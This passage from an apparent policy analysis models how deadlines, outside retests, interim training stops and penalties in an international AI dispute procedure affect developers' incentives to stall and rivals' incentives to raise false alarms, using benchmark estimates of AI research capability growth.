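The panel's deadline saves the most time. Together with the reversed vote, it cuts the total to 21 days without the other two rules. But a deadline could also lead the panel to the wrong answer. If the developer still ran the retests, the panel might have little on day 21 except the testers' original report and the developer's claim that the system had failed. It could then decide that the system was below the threshold, and no halt would follow. Outside retests and adverse inference therefore matter even if they save no more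 days, because they determine what the panel knows at the deadline.

### What the extra days could mean for capability

A recent measure gives a rough idea of how much AI might improve in 180 days. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models released since 2023 could plan AI research. In each of eight tasks, the model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The model could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model that needed 10 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 20 counted as twice as efficient.

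The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Among leading models, efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would rise by a factor of

2<sup>180/91</sup> ≈ 3.9

in 180 days, compared with about 1.2 in 21 days. The uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, which puts the increase over 180 days anywhere from about 2.3-fold to 11-fold.

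Other measures give smaller increases. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' final scores with the experts', ignoring how much chip time the models had used, the scores doubled only every 14.6 months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability falls to a third each year.

| Measure | Increase in 21 days | Increase in 180 days |
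|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at choosing experiments | 1.2 times | 3.9 times |
| Final score compared with experts | 1.03 times | 1.3 times |
| Ability per unit of training computing power | 1.07 times | 1.7 times |

So a factor of four does not mean that a system would be four times as capable or dangerous, or that research would go four times as fast. The tasks gave models a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also assigned the research problems, so they did not measure whether models can choose problems worth solving. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained an invented component, as opposed to tuned, combined or modified versions of known methods.

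The trend might also not apply to a developer in a dispute. It covers less than a year of public releases from several companies, and before December 2025 efficiency took 14 months to double. But Jaffe and Sherburn made only limited efforts to get the best performance from the models, and a typical run by the best one cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. With an expert's budget, a model might have done much better.

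### If work stops during the dispute

Suppose the developer must stop training the system on day 0 and wait for the panel. If this reduces *v* to zero, the developer gains nothing from delay, however long the dispute lasts. The interim stop then makes the largest difference of any rule, because only it completely removes the incentive to delay.

A developer could move its staff and chips to another system. If this preserved a fifth of the gain, or $1 million a day, a 180-day dispute would bring in $180 million and still be profitable, while a 21-day dispute would bring in only $21 million and would not be. An interim stop therefore works better with a deadline, and better still if it also covers similar systems. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could pause a whole class of training runs.

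The deadline also protects a developer whose system turns out to be safe. Under the open-ended charter, an interim stop could hold up such a system for six months, and a competitor's government could extend the delay by withholding consent to resume training.

### If the penalty is too small to matter

A penalty has little effect if it is small or if the decision body is unlikely to impose it. California's SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, which a developer gaining $5 million a day would earn back in less than five hours. If the expected penalty is close to zero, the developer in the example only has to recover the $20 million cost of the dispute, which takes four days, so it would dispute the finding even under the fixed-deadline charter.

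If training continues during the dispute, the panel's deadline makes the largest difference here, because it removes 110 days of the developer's gain from stalling, worth $550 million. Even with the deadline, stalling is still profitable.

Governments could raise the penalty instead, but this would be much harder without a deadline. With a 20% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $4.4 billion to deter a 180-day dispute, compared with $425 million for a 21-day one. A decision body would probably hesitate to impose the larger sum, which would lower *q* and require an even larger penalty.

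### If a rival raises a false alarm

A fast procedure can also help a competitor that wants to stop a safe system. Finke warns that if governments agreed to lift limits only after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A rival could also start a case by reporting a misleading test result. Under the MIRI draft, a government might not need any evidence to stop a competitor's new run, since its inspector could withhold approval.

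Suppose a rival gains $2 million for each day the developer is stopped, and making an accusation costs it $1 million. Under the open-ended charter, the developer keeps training and the rival gains nothing. Under the fixed-deadline charter, the panel might wrongly confirm one false alarm in ten and take 30 days to correct each mistake. On average, a false alarm would then stop the developer for three days and bring the rival $6 million.

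An interim stop from day 0 would make this much worse. Every accusation would stop the developer's work for 21 days before the panel reported, and a rival that made one accusation a month could keep the work stopped most of the time. The rule that best prevents a developer from stalling is therefore also the easiest for a rival to abuse.

Outside retests make the largest difference in this case, if they come before the interim stop. Testers could have five days to try to reproduce the alarming result, and training would stop only if they succeeded. If they wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten, the developer would lose the remaining 16 days in a tenth of cases, and its average loss before the panel reported would fall from 21 days to 1.6. Even that short a delay would be worth more to the rival than the accusation cost, so the agreement would also need a penalty for fabricated evidence,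 but not for honest mistakes.

The five-day check would also give a stalling developer some time. Five days would be worth $25 million, $5 million more than the dispute would cost, so a penalty of just over $25 million with a 20% chance of punishment would be enough to deter it. But testers would have to be able to finish the check in five days. A single TasteVal run can last up to 120 hours, so the check would just fit if they ran all the attempts at the same time. For slower tests, the member states would have to choose between letting a possibly dangerous system train for longer and stopping a developer before anyone had checked the accusation.
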